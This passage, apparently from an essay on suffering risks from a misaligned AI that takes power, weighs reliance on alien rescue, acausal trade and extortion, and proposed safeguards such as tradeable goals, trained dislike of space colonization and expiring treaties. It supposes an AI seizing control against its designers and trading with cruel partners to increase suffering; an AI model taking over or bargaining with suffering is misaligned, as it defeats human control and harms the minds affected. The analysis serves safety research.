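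Relying on rescue could easily do more harm than the rescue does good. If *r* is 7 per cent and people relax, raising the risk of lock-in from 1 per cent to 1.08 per cent, the expected suffering is slightly higher than if there were no rescuers and people had stayed careful. If *r* is 50 per cent, the risk would have to double to cancel the benefit, and if *r* is 99 per cent, it would have to rise a hundredfold.

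That calculation keeps *r* fixed, but *r* falls if other civilizations relax for the same reason. In the earlier example with 60 altruists and 100 AIs that would sell, 40 territories get no relief. If complacency turns ten of the altruists into AIs that cause suffering but would sell, there are 50 altruists and 110 such AIs, so 60 territories get no relief. The number rises by two for each failure because a failure adds a territory that needs help and removes a civilization that could have provided it.

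### What people could do now

Designers could try to avoid goals that make an AI unwilling to trade. For example, they could avoid scoring an AI only by the minds in its own register, and test whether outsiders could supply anything that would advance its goal. Adding Bostrom's porous value would deliberately give the AI a reason to trade. These measures would help if a flawed AI took power despite everyone's efforts. But designers who can control an AI's goal well enough to make it willing to trade may also be able to remove its incentive to build miserable minds, which might be a better use of their skill.

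An AI that trades with humane partners may also trade with cruel ones. Suppose a change in its goal creates a 7 per cent chance that a partner gets it to end all the suffering and a 2 per cent chance that a partner gets it to double the suffering. The change reduces expected suffering by 5 per cent. But if the cruel partners want ten times as much suffering, the change removes 7 per cent and adds 18, so expected suffering rises by 11 per cent. Designers would therefore need some way to make the AI refuse trades that increase suffering, which may be as hard as giving it humane values.

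A different safeguard would limit how far a failed AI spreads. Riché suggests training early AIs to actively dislike colonizing space, then removing this preference once people have an AI they can reliably correct. If the welfare AI stayed in one solar system, it could never use other stars to run its minds. But as Finnveden has observed about training AIs to be kind, an AI that takes over despite its training shows that its designers had limited control over its values. The dislike of colonizing space might not last either. If the training worked too well, people might be unable to remove the preference from an AI with good values. That AI could never send a rescue fleet, and its single solar system would give it little to trade.

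Laws and institutions could keep some decisions open for longer. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests clauses that make major treaties on space resources and the rights of digital beings expire unless governments renew them. It also suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and institutions that prevent any one country or company from dominating advanced AI. These measures would give people time to notice that a scoring rule rewards misery before anyone applies it to many stars. The ban could backfire if careful governments observed it while a reckless one ignored it. Dividing power also leaves more parties able to threaten one another, and some might use suffering as leverage.

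People could also try to warn potential rescuers, or at least neighbours who might need to defend themselves. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes sending a short message to nearby stars with existing transmitters, such as those of NASA's Deep Space Network, which communicates with spacecraft. According to the post, however, the idea would seem strange to most people and could damage the credibility of AI safety work. The message is also unlikely to reach a rescuer soon if the nearest civilization able to help is about a billion light years away. Even a small loss of support for preventing the disaster could outweigh the benefit of sending it.

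Research into acausal trade would be less conspicuous. *Acausal normalcy* argues that the subject contains no powerful information hazards (ideas that do harm when people learn them) that survive clear and careful reasoning. But some people and young AIs will reason badly. Kokotajlo's commitment races arise because an agent may gain by committing before it has thought things through. A published estimate of what benefactors would give up to stop suffering could also help an extortionist decide how much to demand. Researchers can reduce that danger by working on how to recognise and refuse extortion before they publish such estimates.
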